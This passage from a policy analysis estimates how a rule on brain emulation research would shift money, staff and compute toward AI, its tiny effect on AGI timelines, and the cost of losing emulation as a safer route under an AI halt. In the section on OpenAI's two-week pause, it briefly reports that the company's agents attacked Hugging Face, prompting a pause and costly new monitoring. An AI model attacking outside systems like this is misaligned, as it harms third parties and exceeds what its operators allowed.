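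These estimates assume, very generously, that each of the 14,000 GPUs equals an H100 and that the emulation project had the machine to itself all year. If all 14,000 switched to AI, they would add 0.035% to the world's capacity. With the central values of c, l and m, about 2,000 would switch, adding 0.005%. On the same forecast, world capacity grows by about 60,000 H100-equivalents a day during 2026, so all 14,000 would equal less than six hours of growth.

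The real figure would be smaller still. Each GPU in the Fudan machine had 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Schons, while an H100 has 80. Measured by memory, the machine equals about 2,800 H100s. The researchers ran their model on a supercomputer that other scientists could use for other problems, so a rule would free some hours on its schedule, and there is no particular reason to expect an AI company to get them.

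The machine would not be especially good for training AI either. The simulation ran slowly because the links between GPUs could not carry messages fast enough, which left the chips idle much of the time. Training a large neural network also requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so slow links would slow it too. The machine could still train smaller networks, or run many separate jobs that need little communication.

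Newer hardware would transfer much better. A cluster of H100s bought for emulation would be more useful for machine learning, because a brain model leaves the chips' fastest circuits idle. Connectomics already uses such chips for machine learning. Schons's budgets for a mouse connectome include 1,000 H100s, mainly to trace neurons. An AI developer could use these immediately, but they are 0.0025% of the expected world total.

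Computing power could become the largest part of the redirected effort if somebody began running human emulations. Each would need about 20,000 H100-equivalents, so a ban on 100 of them would release about two million, or 5% of the capacity expected for the end of 2026. These would be modern chips in large clusters, which is what AI developers want. But most forecasts put human emulations decades away, and by then the same amount of computing power will be a much smaller share of the total.

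### Three cases

The central case assumes an emulation rule of fairly wide scope and plausible responses to it. A second case sets c, l and m all to 1, so that everyone and everything in emulation moves to AI. Nobody expects this, but it gives an upper limit for a rule on today's field. In the third case a rule covers all neuroscience concerned with computation, and all of that moves. It uses $2 billion a year and the 5,000 people whom Zanichelli and colleagues give as a likely maximum for emulation and its neighbouring fields. (Dividing one by the other gives the $400,000 per researcher used above.)

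The last row of the table is for the same broad rule, but with the central values of c, l and m. The percentages are based on totals of $150 billion for AI research and 15,000 frontier researchers.

| Case | Money per year | People | Share of AI research spending | Share of frontier AI staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | $4.3 million | 72 | 0.003% | 0.5% |
| All of emulation moves | $30 million | 500 | 0.02% | 3.3% |
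| All computation-related neuroscience moves | $2 billion | 5,000 | 1.3% | 33% |
| The same broad rule, with central shares | $288 million | 720 | 0.2% | 4.8% |

Only the broad rule produces numbers that an AI company might notice. A third more staff would be a serious change, though many of the 5,000 would have no relevant skills. Even the 720 people in the last row would be useful if most of them could program.

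But it is hard to imagine a government adopting the broad rule. To prevent suffering in software, it would have to stop scientists from studying how brains process information, including work that hospitals and drug companies rely on. De novo AI would also lose the benefit of that research, which would offset some of its gain in staff. Critics of a narrow emulation rule cannot use the numbers for the broad one.

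The central case is well below the limit because it multiplies three shares. Even with a higher value for each share, it is difficult to get far above 72. Setting c to 0.9, l to 0.8 and m to 0.5 gives 180.

### Which assumption matters most

The formula multiplies its factors together, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The most uncertain factors therefore contribute the most uncertainty to the estimate. The next table shows how the result changes when one factor varies and the others stay at their central values.

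| Factor | Range | Money per year | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, effort in emulation | $15–75 million; 200–500 people | $2.2–10.8 million | 29–72 |
| c, share covered | 0.1–1 | $0.5–5.4 million | 9–90 |
| l, share that leaves | 0.2–0.9 | $1.4–6.5 million | 24–108 |
| m, share of leavers going into AI | 0.05–0.6 | $0.7–8.6 million | 12–144 |

The share of leavers who go into AI is the number most worth measuring, because it has the widest range, a factor of 12, and could raise the staff estimate the most. The share covered by the restrictions is almost as uncertain, but nearly all of its range lies below the central value. Lawmakers control that share directly, and a rule limited to running emulations would redirect only about nine people.

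The size of the field could raise the money estimate more than any other factor. If every factor took its highest value at once, the rule would redirect about $40 million a year and 270 people. That is 0.03% of AI research spending and 1.8% of frontier staff.

The size of the field will also change. djbinder expects total spending on emulation to reach $600 million after ten years and $3 billion after twenty, if AGI has not arrived by then. Spending in the second decade would average $240 million a year. With the same shares, a rule adopted in the late 2030s would redirect about $35 million a year, eight times as much as one adopted now. That would be a larger share of AI research than today's 0.003% only if emulation grew faster than AI over the same years.

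## What the moved effort would do to AI timelines

In the central case, the redirected money would bring AGI forward by about a minute and the redirected staff by about eight hours. The staff figure is much less certain. It rises to 2.4 days if the speed of AI progress depends only on researchers, and falls to zero if extra researchers can achieve nothing without extra computing power.

### From extra effort to time saved

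Suppose that AGI, or any other milestone, needs a fixed total of input, counted in dollars or in years of work. The field now receives an input of I a year, which grows at a rate g, and without a rule it would reach the milestone in T years. A rule adds a constant amount A every year. The time saved follows in three steps:

1. Over T years, the extra input adds up to A × T.
2. By the end of that period, the field's own input has grown to I × e^(gT) a year.
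3. The extra input replaces the last stretch of the field's own work. Dividing the extra input by the field's yearly input at that point gives the length of the stretch.

time saved ≈ (A × T) / (I × e^(gT)) = (A / I) × T × e^(−gT)

The approximation is accurate when the time saved is short compared with T. The last factor is needed because the field keeps growing, so a year of work added today replaces much less than a year of the field's work later.

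A fixed total of research effort can account for discoveries getting harder to make. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from the economist Charles Jones's model of innovation, in which each advance can make the next one harder. If doubling the effort in a given year doubles its contribution, the level of technology in that model depends only on the total research effort so far. Diminishing returns make the required total larger, but a forecast of T should already allow for that, so they do not change the formula.

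### Money

For I, take the $725 billion of capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026. The same four companies spent $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Spending therefore grew by a factor of 1.77, and g is the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.57. With the milestone five years away, the central $4.3 million a year gives

($4.3 million / $725 billion) × 5 × e^(−2.85) ≈ 0.0000017 years ≈ 54 seconds

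Simple division gives the same result as the exponential calculation. Five years of redirected money comes to $21.5 million. After five more years of 77% growth, the four companies would be spending about $12.5 trillion a year, or $24 million a minute, so they would spend that much in just under a minute.

Spending on that scale is hard to believe. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) points out that if the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic kept tripling every year, it would equal the whole world economy in about six years. But slower growth does not change the result much. If capital spending stayed at $725 billion a year, the redirected money would save 16 minutes. Growth could also be faster, since a table in The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* (2026) puts the 2025 total at only $360 billion. With growth calculated from that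 total, the redirected money would save 28 seconds.

Capital spending also pays for a lot besides frontier research. The leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, as the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) indicates. The next table therefore adds a comparison with the earlier figure of $150 billion for AI research and development, assuming it also grows 77% a year.

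| Redirected each year | Compared with capital spending | Compared with AI research spending |
|---|---|---|
| $4.3 million (central case) | 54 seconds | 4 minutes |
| $30 million (all of emulation) | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| $2 billion (all computation-related neuroscience) | 7 hours | 34 hours |

At $1.5 billion a year, the middle of djbinder's range for this kind of neuroscience, the last row would show 5 hours and 25 hours.

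Giving all the money to one leading company would not help much either, because its budget grows even faster. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If that growth continued and OpenAI received the whole $4.3 million each year, it would reach the milestone 56 seconds earlier. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's computing bill at close to $40 billion a year, growing fourfold annually, so the same money would help Anthropic reach the milestone 17 seconds earlier.

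These results also assume that an extra dollar is as useful as the average dollar. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's expansion. A company that can already raise the money it wants but is waiting for chips or power would gain less from another $4.3 million than the formula implies.

### Staff

Nobody publishes a reliable count of frontier AI researchers, but revenue figures allow a rough estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of around $55 billion at the end of March 2026, according to You and Bye, and Anthropic probably accounted for a little over half. In May, Epoch AI estimated revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. Dividing each company's revenue by its revenue per employee gives roughly 6,000 employees in all, including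 sales and support staff. If we add Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers and exclude non-researchers, a total of 10,000 to 15,000 researchers is plausible.

Wider definitions give much larger numbers. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, reports that China's AI research workforce grew from under 10,000 people in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024, which is growth of at least 20% a year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts about 519,000 people in AI development jobs in the United States. Most of them adapt or deploy existing systems, so their number is a poor basis for estimating when AGI arrives.

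Growth is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Five years of doubling would turn 15,000 researchers into 480,000, which is hard to imagine. The first two rows use a deliberately slow growth rate of 30%, which favours critics of emulation rules. All rows assume that the milestone is five years away.

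| Researchers today | Yearly growth | Time saved by 72 people | Time saved by 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30% | 3.5 days | 25 days |
| 15,000 | 30% | 2.4 days | 16 days |
| 15,000 | 100% | 7 hours | 1.9 days |
| 15,000 | 200% | 52 minutes | 6 hours |
| 52,000 | 20% | 1 day | 7 days |

The estimated effect is far larger when the moved effort is measured in staff rather than money, for two reasons. First, the 72 people are about 0.5% of 15,000 researchers, whereas $4.3 million is 0.0006% of $725 billion. Second, the workforce is assumed to grow more slowly than capital spending, so the people who move are diluted much less than the money. After five years, the workforce is 3.7 times its present size at 30% annual growth, while capital spending is 17 times its present size at 77%.

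Redirected computing power matters as little as redirected money. The central case frees about 2,000 graphics chips, out of world capacity equal to some 40 million H100s. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues quote, those chips would save about 20 minutes of growth.

### Does a different AGI date change the answer?

The newcomers save the most time if AGI arrives at an intermediate date, T = 1/g in the formula. If it arrives earlier, they have less time to contribute, and if it arrives later, their contribution is diluted in a much bigger field.

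| Years until the milestone | $4.3 million a year | 72 people among 15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 minutes | 2.1 days |
| 5 | 54 seconds | 2.4 days |
| 10 | 6 seconds | 1.3 days |

At these growth rates, the moved effort would shift AI timelines by at most about two minutes if measured in money, or 2.5 days if measured in staff, whatever the forecast date for AGI. The money figure is for a milestone 21 months away, and the staff figure is for one nearly four years away.

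### How much an extra researcher adds

The staff estimates assume that newcomers are as productive as existing staff and that the pace of progress depends only on labour. Both assumptions inflate the estimated time saved.

Newcomers will not be fully productive at once, because research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that have worked together (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026). If newcomers contributed nothing in their first year, the time saved would fall by a fifth if the milestone were five years away, and by half if it were two years away.

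The second assumption is further from the truth, because AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Economists measure an input's contribution by its *elasticity*, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends efficiently, an input's elasticity equals its share of the budget. If the two differed, the company could get more research by moving money between chips and people.

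One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training frontier models. On that figure, 0.5% more staff produces 0.16% more research, and the saving for 72 people falls from 2.4 days to 19 hours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an elasticity of 0.7, taken from labour's share of research spending across the American economy, which would give 1.7 days. Labour's share is probably lower at AI companies, and may be below a third, because they need billions of dollars' worth of chips and most laboratories do not.

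Better algorithms are also only one source of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as depending on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the computing power used for training. They cite growth of about threefold a year in algorithmic efficiency and four- to fivefold in computing power. Because the two multiply, their contributions can be compared by taking logarithms, which gives algorithms about 42% of the combined growth. If the newcomers improve only the algorithms, the 19 hours fall to about eight, and the figure for all 500 people becomes 2.3 days.

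Eight hours (0.011 months) can serve as a central value for m₁. This is less than the roughly one-day delay that djbinder's method gives for lost spillovers, but neither number is accurate enough to show which effect is larger.

People working at the same time also duplicate each other's efforts. If doubling research effort in a given year produced only 1.4 times as much progress, the original 2.4 days would fall to about 1.7, before any of the other corrections.

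### Can people replace computing power?

The budget-share method works for small changes at today's mix of staff and chips. That mix is changing, and the outcome depends on whether skilled people can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this using data on hiring and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

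Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. In the first model, companies responded by using so much more computing that wages became a smaller share of research costs. This implies that computing and labour are good substitutes, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (anything above 1 means that companies can readily replace one with the other). If so, 72 extra people would always add something, but less each year as computing took over more of the work.

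Their second model counts experiments close in size to the newest AI models, which get more expensive as those models grow, even though each calculation gets cheaper. This gives an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, so the 72 people would save no time.

The data are not good enough to show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. More recent evidence contradicts that ratio. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, find that most research computing goes into experiments, synthetic data and models that companies never release. An error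 in the ratio would not bias the results if it were the same every year, but a ratio that changed over the decade would bias them, especially those of the second model.

If experiments use most of the computing power, a shortage of experiments could plausibly limit what newcomers could do. At a company with a fixed supply of chips, a new researcher has to take chips from a colleague, so the company gains only if the newcomer has better ideas for using them.

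### When AI does the research

AI systems increasingly do AI research, so a small speedup might lead to a larger one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a bigger one in the next round of development, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away.

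Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has recently made it about 9% more productive, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but that the effect is getting stronger.

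Feedback at its strongest would roughly double the 2.4 days saved. In that extreme case, the speed of progress depends only on how good AI already is, so anything that put the field one day ahead would bring every later milestone forward by one day. The difference in capability on a particular date might become enormous, but the head start would still be one day. The formula's discount for growth disappears, and the time saved is the newcomers' share of the workforce, added up over the years. For 72 people among 15,000, with the workforce growing at 30%, that comes to 1.3% of a year, or about five days, if labour alone sets the pace.

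AI labour could also make the newcomers matter less. Agents that work alone reduce the newcomers' share of the total research effort, although tools that speed up every researcher equally leave it unchanged. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently doubled about every month.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a reason why human work might become more valuable instead. In its model, research consists of many tasks that all have to be done, and AI gradually takes over more of them. The tasks that only people can do then limit the pace of research, so people who are good at them become very valuable. If those tasks turn out to be choosing research directions and judging odd results, an experienced modeller from an emulation project might be useful, but a microscopist with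 no background in machine learning probably would not be.

### One exceptional person

Companies evidently believe that individual researchers matter. In June 2026, The Information reported that Noam Shazeer, whose work underpinned the generative AI boom, was leaving Google for OpenAI. His move didn't change how many people of his ability worked on AI, but a similarly able researcher moving from brain emulation would add to that number.

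Suppose AI researchers collectively produce one idea every five years that brings AGI forward by a year. The 72 newcomers would make up an average of 0.27% of the field over those five years, so they would have about a 0.27% chance of contributing another such idea. On average, they would bring AGI forward by one day, which is three times the central estimate, but they would almost certainly not bring it forward at all.

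A year is a lot to credit to one person, because other researchers are usually working on the same problem. If somebody else would have had the idea three months later, the average gain is six hours. The 2.4-day estimate also already includes some of this effect, because it assumes the newcomers are typical members of a field whose past progress came partly from exceptional people. An average doesn't show the small chance of a large effect, and a government worried mainly about the worst case could reasonably give that chance extra weight.

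### OpenAI's two-week pause

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models intended for release. The company used the time to secure its research systems after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and some smaller experiments were still paused in September.

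OpenAI spends $50 billion a year on computing, or about $1.9 billion every two weeks. In the central case, five years of redirected money totals $21.5 million, about 1% of that two-week spending. The pause affected only part of OpenAI's computing power, but if it idled even a tenth, the idle computing was worth about nine times the redirected money.

The comparison with staff is closer. If OpenAI carried out a fifth of all frontier research and had stopped all of it for two weeks, the field would have lost 2.8 days of work at its present size. With the same 30% growth, a milestone five years away would arrive 18 hours later, or about eight hours later if the pause affected only algorithms. Seventy-two people working for five years would roughly offset that delay. The actual pause was narrower, so it probably caused a shorter delay, and OpenAI may have recovered some of the lost time by running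 other work on the idle chips.

The safeguards OpenAI added also have a continuing cost. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Monitoring $22 million of that work a year would therefore cost about $4.4 million, which is about as much as an emulation rule would redirect to the entire AI industry.

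## Whether a rule would remove a safer route to advanced AI

The lost option, the last term in the formula for ΔR, matters only if emulation would have been ready in time to replace more advanced de novo AI. Current forecasts suggest that it would be ready in time only if governments first halt frontier AI. With djbinder's rough inputs for that case, a permanent ban on emulation raises the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points.

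### Progress on worm, fly and mouse

No computer model yet reproduces everything an animal does, even for the worm with its 300 neurons. Researchers lack data on how each neuron responds and how its connections change. Hardware is not the obstacle, since a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, as Schons points out in Asimov Press. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who is trying to build digital brains of small animals, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that the worm's wiring diagram has not been enough. He wants to add the chemical signature of every connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

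Such recordings are hard to make, even in a worm. The best cover about half of its neurons when researchers hold it still, and less than a third when it can crawl. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. The leading worm model, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movement but cannot learn, because the strengths of its synapses are fixed.

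Work on the fruit fly has gone further. In 2024 researchers at UC Berkeley published a model with the complete wiring of the fly's brain. When they sent simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons, the resulting activity across the network matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with feeding, and the model could not fly, learn or sing to a mate.

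Modellers most need recordings of neural activity and a wiring diagram from the same animal. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google Research recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish while it performed tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. The project began in 2019 and has cost more than $10 million. The team expected to finish the wiring diagram in 2026.

Researchers have modelled only pieces of the mouse brain. In May 2026, the Allen Institute in Seattle cited a model of one column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the mouse's 70 million. Microscopes can follow a million cells about 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second. Recording every neuron in the mouse brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion a second, or 700 times as many. The McGovern Institute reports that the wiring diagram will take 10 to 15 years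 to finish, while Schons estimates five. Both could be right, because Schons assumes the work is funded.

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly-sized brain within three to eight years, also for about $100 million. The Allen Institute gives the same range, but its estimate is not independent, because its investigator Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the 2025 report with Schons.

### When a human emulation might arrive

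Early forecasts focused on computing. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million dollars would buy enough processing power if past trends continued. Their estimates were 2019 for a network of simple spiking neurons and 2033 for a model that also tracks electrical activity in the separate parts of each neuron. These dates covered only the hardware, and emulation would also depend on progress in scanning and neuroscience. In *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century* (2013), Eth, Foust and Whale thought the most likely outcome was that somebody would achieve emulation by 2063.

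*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) combined the requirements in 100,000 random scenarios. The scenarios varied in how much detail an emulation needs, how much a project can spend on computing, and how long the scanning and the neuroscience take. Emulation became possible once the last requirement was met. Of the scenarios in which emulation ever arrived, it did so before 2040 in 2.4%, by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three quarters. Most of the inputs were Sandberg's own guesses. With an older set of data on computing prices, the median moved to 2059.

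Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the scenarios, and neuroscience in 35%. Judging by the worm, neuroscience now looks like the greater obstacle. Sandberg warned that if neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could come suddenly, after years in which outsiders saw no progress. *Will We Hit a Wall?* (Alstott, 2014) gives a reason to expect delay instead. Most forecasts consider only some of the technologies that emulation depends on, and slow progress on any of the others could delay it. The rules of long-term plasticity may be such a bottleneck, because almost nobody is working on them.

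Schons's article in Asimov Press gives the most recent detailed estimate: a mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one, costing tens of billions of dollars, by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic, and they assume that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay the first human emulation until the late 2090s. Costs could be ten times higher. He doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue.

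Even then, the result would probably be a generic brain, and djbinder adds that Schons seems to mean a model with fixed synapses. Most plans for using emulation to make AI safer need an emulation of a particular, trusted person that can keep learning, which would take even longer.

### How this compares with AGI forecasts

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for RAND, an American research organisation, of forecasts of AGI. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it. The table shows the review's main results alongside the forecasts for emulation.

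| Milestone | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, according to some leaders of AI companies | Within 1–4 years | 2026 |
| AGI, according to prediction markets and models of computing trends | 2030s | 2026 |
| Machines that outperform people at every task, survey of AI researchers | 2047 (median) | 2023 |
| Full automation of labour, same survey | 2116 (median) | 2023 |
| First human emulation, according to Schons | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later | 2026 |
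| First human emulation, random scenarios | 2064 (median) | 2014 |

If AGI arrives in the 2030s, emulation has almost no chance of coming first. If AGI arrives in 2047, the survey median, emulation has about a 15% chance of having arrived by then, assuming that it is possible at all. This estimate comes from a straight line between Sandberg's figures for 2040 and 2053. Schons's dates suggest a lower chance.

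Emulation would probably come well before 2116. But 2116 is the forecast for the full automation of labour, which requires businesses to adopt the technology everywhere, and AI could become dangerous long before then. The slow forecasts have also become earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that the 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey a year before.

### What experts on digital minds expect

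*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) offers indirect evidence. It reports an early 2025 survey of 67 people about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds; 18 specialists in AI research and policy; 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics; seven professional forecasters; and four people who claimed no specific expertise. They counted only systems that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human.

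The survey asked which types of system could have experiences in principle, and then which type would be the first to have them. These are the median answers:

| Type of system | Could have experiences in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning | 70% | 50% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum systems | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind ever | – | 20% |

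Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely to be capable of consciousness but expected machine learning to achieve it first. In their comments, they cited the money going into machine learning and the record of earlier brain projects, including part of Europe's Human Brain Project, which did not deliver what it had promised. In the mean answers, brain simulations received a little under a quarter of the probability not assigned to "never".

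In the survey, the median estimate of the chance that any digital mind would come before AGI was 27.5%. That includes machine learning systems, so the figure for emulations alone should be much lower. The survey had no question about when emulation would arrive. One comment was that emulation could come before AGI only if governments coordinated a moratorium on machine learning.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. That bias would tend to raise the estimates for brain simulations too, so the low figure of 15% is hard to attribute to a sceptical sample.

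### If AGI comes first

AGI could speed up emulation a great deal, but djbinder thinks physical work would still take a year or more. Three stages have to happen mostly one after another:

1. **Learning how neurons change (3 to 12 months).** Each batch of lab-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature, and researchers would need at least two batches, one to derive the rules and another to check them.
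2. **Testing on a mouse (2 to 4 months).** Researchers would scan a mouse brain, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with the animal's. Every mistake would cost more weeks.
3. **Scanning a human brain (2 to 4 months).** This speed requires thousands of microscopes working in parallel.

The stages add up to 7 to 20 months. djbinder thinks about six months is possible only if simulations replace most of the experiments, everything works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment. A careful project might also test a monkey before a person.

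By then AGI would already exist, so emulation could be an alternative only to the more powerful systems that came next. Companies would have to stop improving their AI for a year or more while they waited for a slower and far more expensive kind of mind. djbinder sees no prospect of such a pause without a global moratorium.

### Emulation under a halt on AI

Bradley and Saad imagine such a halt in their story of Emma. In the late 2030s, cyberattacks cripple infrastructure, drone wars kill large numbers of civilians, and automation leads to economic turmoil. Governments respond by banning anything more advanced than the leading system of 2030, which the story calls GPT-7. Companies keep improving models of that size, but none reaches AGI.

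Scientists come to see emulation as the best path to AGI only in about 2080, after decades of progress in brain imaging and modelling, helped by automated research. By then OpenMind, the company that makes Emma, has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys. Its work is legal because the ban covers only models that exceed certain benchmarks, and OpenMind's models do not.

In the story, emulation becomes promising more than 40 years after the ban, even with help from AI at the level of GPT-7. If a halt began after AGI, emulation might follow within a year or two, because AGI could do much of the research. A halt early enough to prevent AGI therefore has to last for decades before emulation can replace AGI.

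Parts of the story would need enormous computing power. OpenMind puts Emma through about 10 million subjective years of testing in just under two calendar years. At five times human speed, that would require about a million copies running at once. At 20,000 H100-equivalents per copy, this would take roughly 500 times the AI computing capacity the world is expected to have at the end of 2026. That may be possible by 2080, but only if chips keep improving throughout the halt.

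Under a halt, people who reject emulation can keep waiting and do not have to build de novo AI. If the halt lasted forever, more advanced AI would pose no risk that emulations could reduce. Emulations lower the risk only if they arrive before the halt ends and help people handle the AI built afterward.

Emulation could also affect how long a halt on AI lasts. A legal route to more capable machines might reduce the pressure to lift the limits on AI. If emulation were restricted too, investors could build neither kind of mind and would have more reason to lobby against both laws. But emulated researchers might find ways to build powerful AI with less hardware, which would make the halt harder to enforce. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

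### How likely is a long halt?

djbinder puts the chance that world politics would permit a moratorium at 10%, assuming that emulations are useful for safety. That estimate dates from April 2026. Since then, OpenAI's pause and public calls to slow AI down have made a halt easier to imagine.

But companies and lawmakers have done little so far by comparison. OpenAI's two-week pause left other developers free to continue. A one-year halt would last 26 times as long and would have to bind every leading developer, including those in China. The bill from Sanders and Casar, still in committee, would apply only in the United States.

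Governments might act much faster after a disaster, as they do in Emma's world. Any probability from 5% to 30% seems defensible for some kind of halt. A halt lasting decades is much less likely, since it would have to survive changes of government in several countries while better chips made it easier to break.

### The cost of a permanent ban

djbinder's memo supplies three inputs for estimating p × b, the lost-option term:

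- There is a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle, meaning that copies of trusted people offer a safety benefit that nobody can get more cheaply in another way.
- If so, there is a 10% chance that world politics permits a moratorium.
- In that case, having emulations before the moratorium breaks down lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1,000 basis points, or 10 percentage points.

A permanent ban on emulation would remove all of this benefit:

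0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 basis points

djbinder used these inputs to value extra funding for emulation. Applying them to a ban is an extrapolation that djbinder has not made or endorsed. The memo calls its own framework very stylised, and the 1,000 basis points are meant to be generous.

The inputs are easy to dispute. In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that an emulated person could increase their own intelligence and then somehow prevent AGI from killing everyone. Someone who finds that plausible would put the chance that emulation is useful far above 10%. A sceptic might think that ordinary people with good AI tools could do almost anything an emulation could. The next table shows the results under different views.

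| View | Emulations useful | Halt permitted | Risk avoided (basis points) | Cost of permanent ban (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| djbinder's inputs | 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Halt less likely | 10% | 5% | 1,000 | 5 |
| Halt more likely | 10% | 30% | 1,000 | 30 |
| Emulations as likely useful as not | 50% | 10% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Optimistic about both | 50% | 30% | 1,000 | 150 |
| Sceptical about everything | 2% | 5% | 500 | 0.5 |

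The top of the range is 300 times the bottom. At 150 basis points, losing the option would be a serious objection to a permanent ban, regardless of what happened to the field's staff and money.

These figures also leave out the chance that emulations do harm. Suppose emulations have a 10% chance of being useful and an equal chance of raising the risk by 500 basis points, and that a halt is equally likely in either case. A ban would then raise the risk by 5 basis points instead of 10. If the harm were as large as the benefit, a ban would leave the overall risk unchanged.

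Slow AI progress could make emulation useful even without a halt. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AGI takes until 2047 or later, and a 30% chance that emulation then comes first. If people would choose to rely on it one time in five, djbinder's other inputs give

0.25 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.5 basis points

This is a small addition to the central figure, and each of the first three numbers is a guess.

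### A halt has to last long enough

The 10 basis points are a maximum, which applies only if emulations would always be ready before the halt ended. Let T be the time needed to build emulations and L the average length of a halt. If a halt is equally likely to collapse in any month, as djbinder assumes, it lasts long enough with probability e^(−T/L). Multiplying this probability by 10 basis points gives the loss from a permanent ban.

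| Average length of halt | Emulation takes 1 year | Emulation takes 20 years | Emulation takes 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 years | 9.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 50 years | 9.8 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

The one-year column applies to a halt that begins after AGI. The 20-year and 40-year columns apply to a halt that prevents AGI. Twenty years is close to Schons's optimistic date, and 40 years is closer to Emma's world. A halt that prevents AGI would have to last a very long time before losing the option made a difference of nearly 10 basis points.

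A constant chance of collapse may be too pessimistic for a moratorium that has lasted 20 years, since it may have inspectors, treaties and public support that a new one lacks. But cheaper chips would make collapse more likely, so the constant rate is a reasonable compromise.

### Rules that governments can lift

A temporary rule costs much less, because it delays emulation without removing it. If the rule adds a delay of D, the loss is the chance that the halt lasts until emulations would have been ready but collapses during the delay:

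lost option = 10 × e^(−T/L) × (1 − e^(−D/L)) basis points

For a permanent ban, D is infinite and the last factor is 1.

A government could forbid all emulation research now and repeal the rule as soon as a halt begins after AGI. djbinder estimates that the whole field's earlier work would save about one month at that point if AGI is five years away and three months if it is 20 years away, because AGI could quickly redo most of it. The rule would therefore delay emulation by one to three months. If emulation takes a year to build and halts last a year on average, the loss from the rule is between 0.3 and 0.8 basis points.

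Slow repeal could matter more than the lost research. If lawmakers took six months to lift the rule after the halt began, the delay would grow from one month to seven, and the harm from the rule would rise from 0.3 to 1.6 basis points. A rule that lapsed automatically when a halt began would avoid the extra six months.

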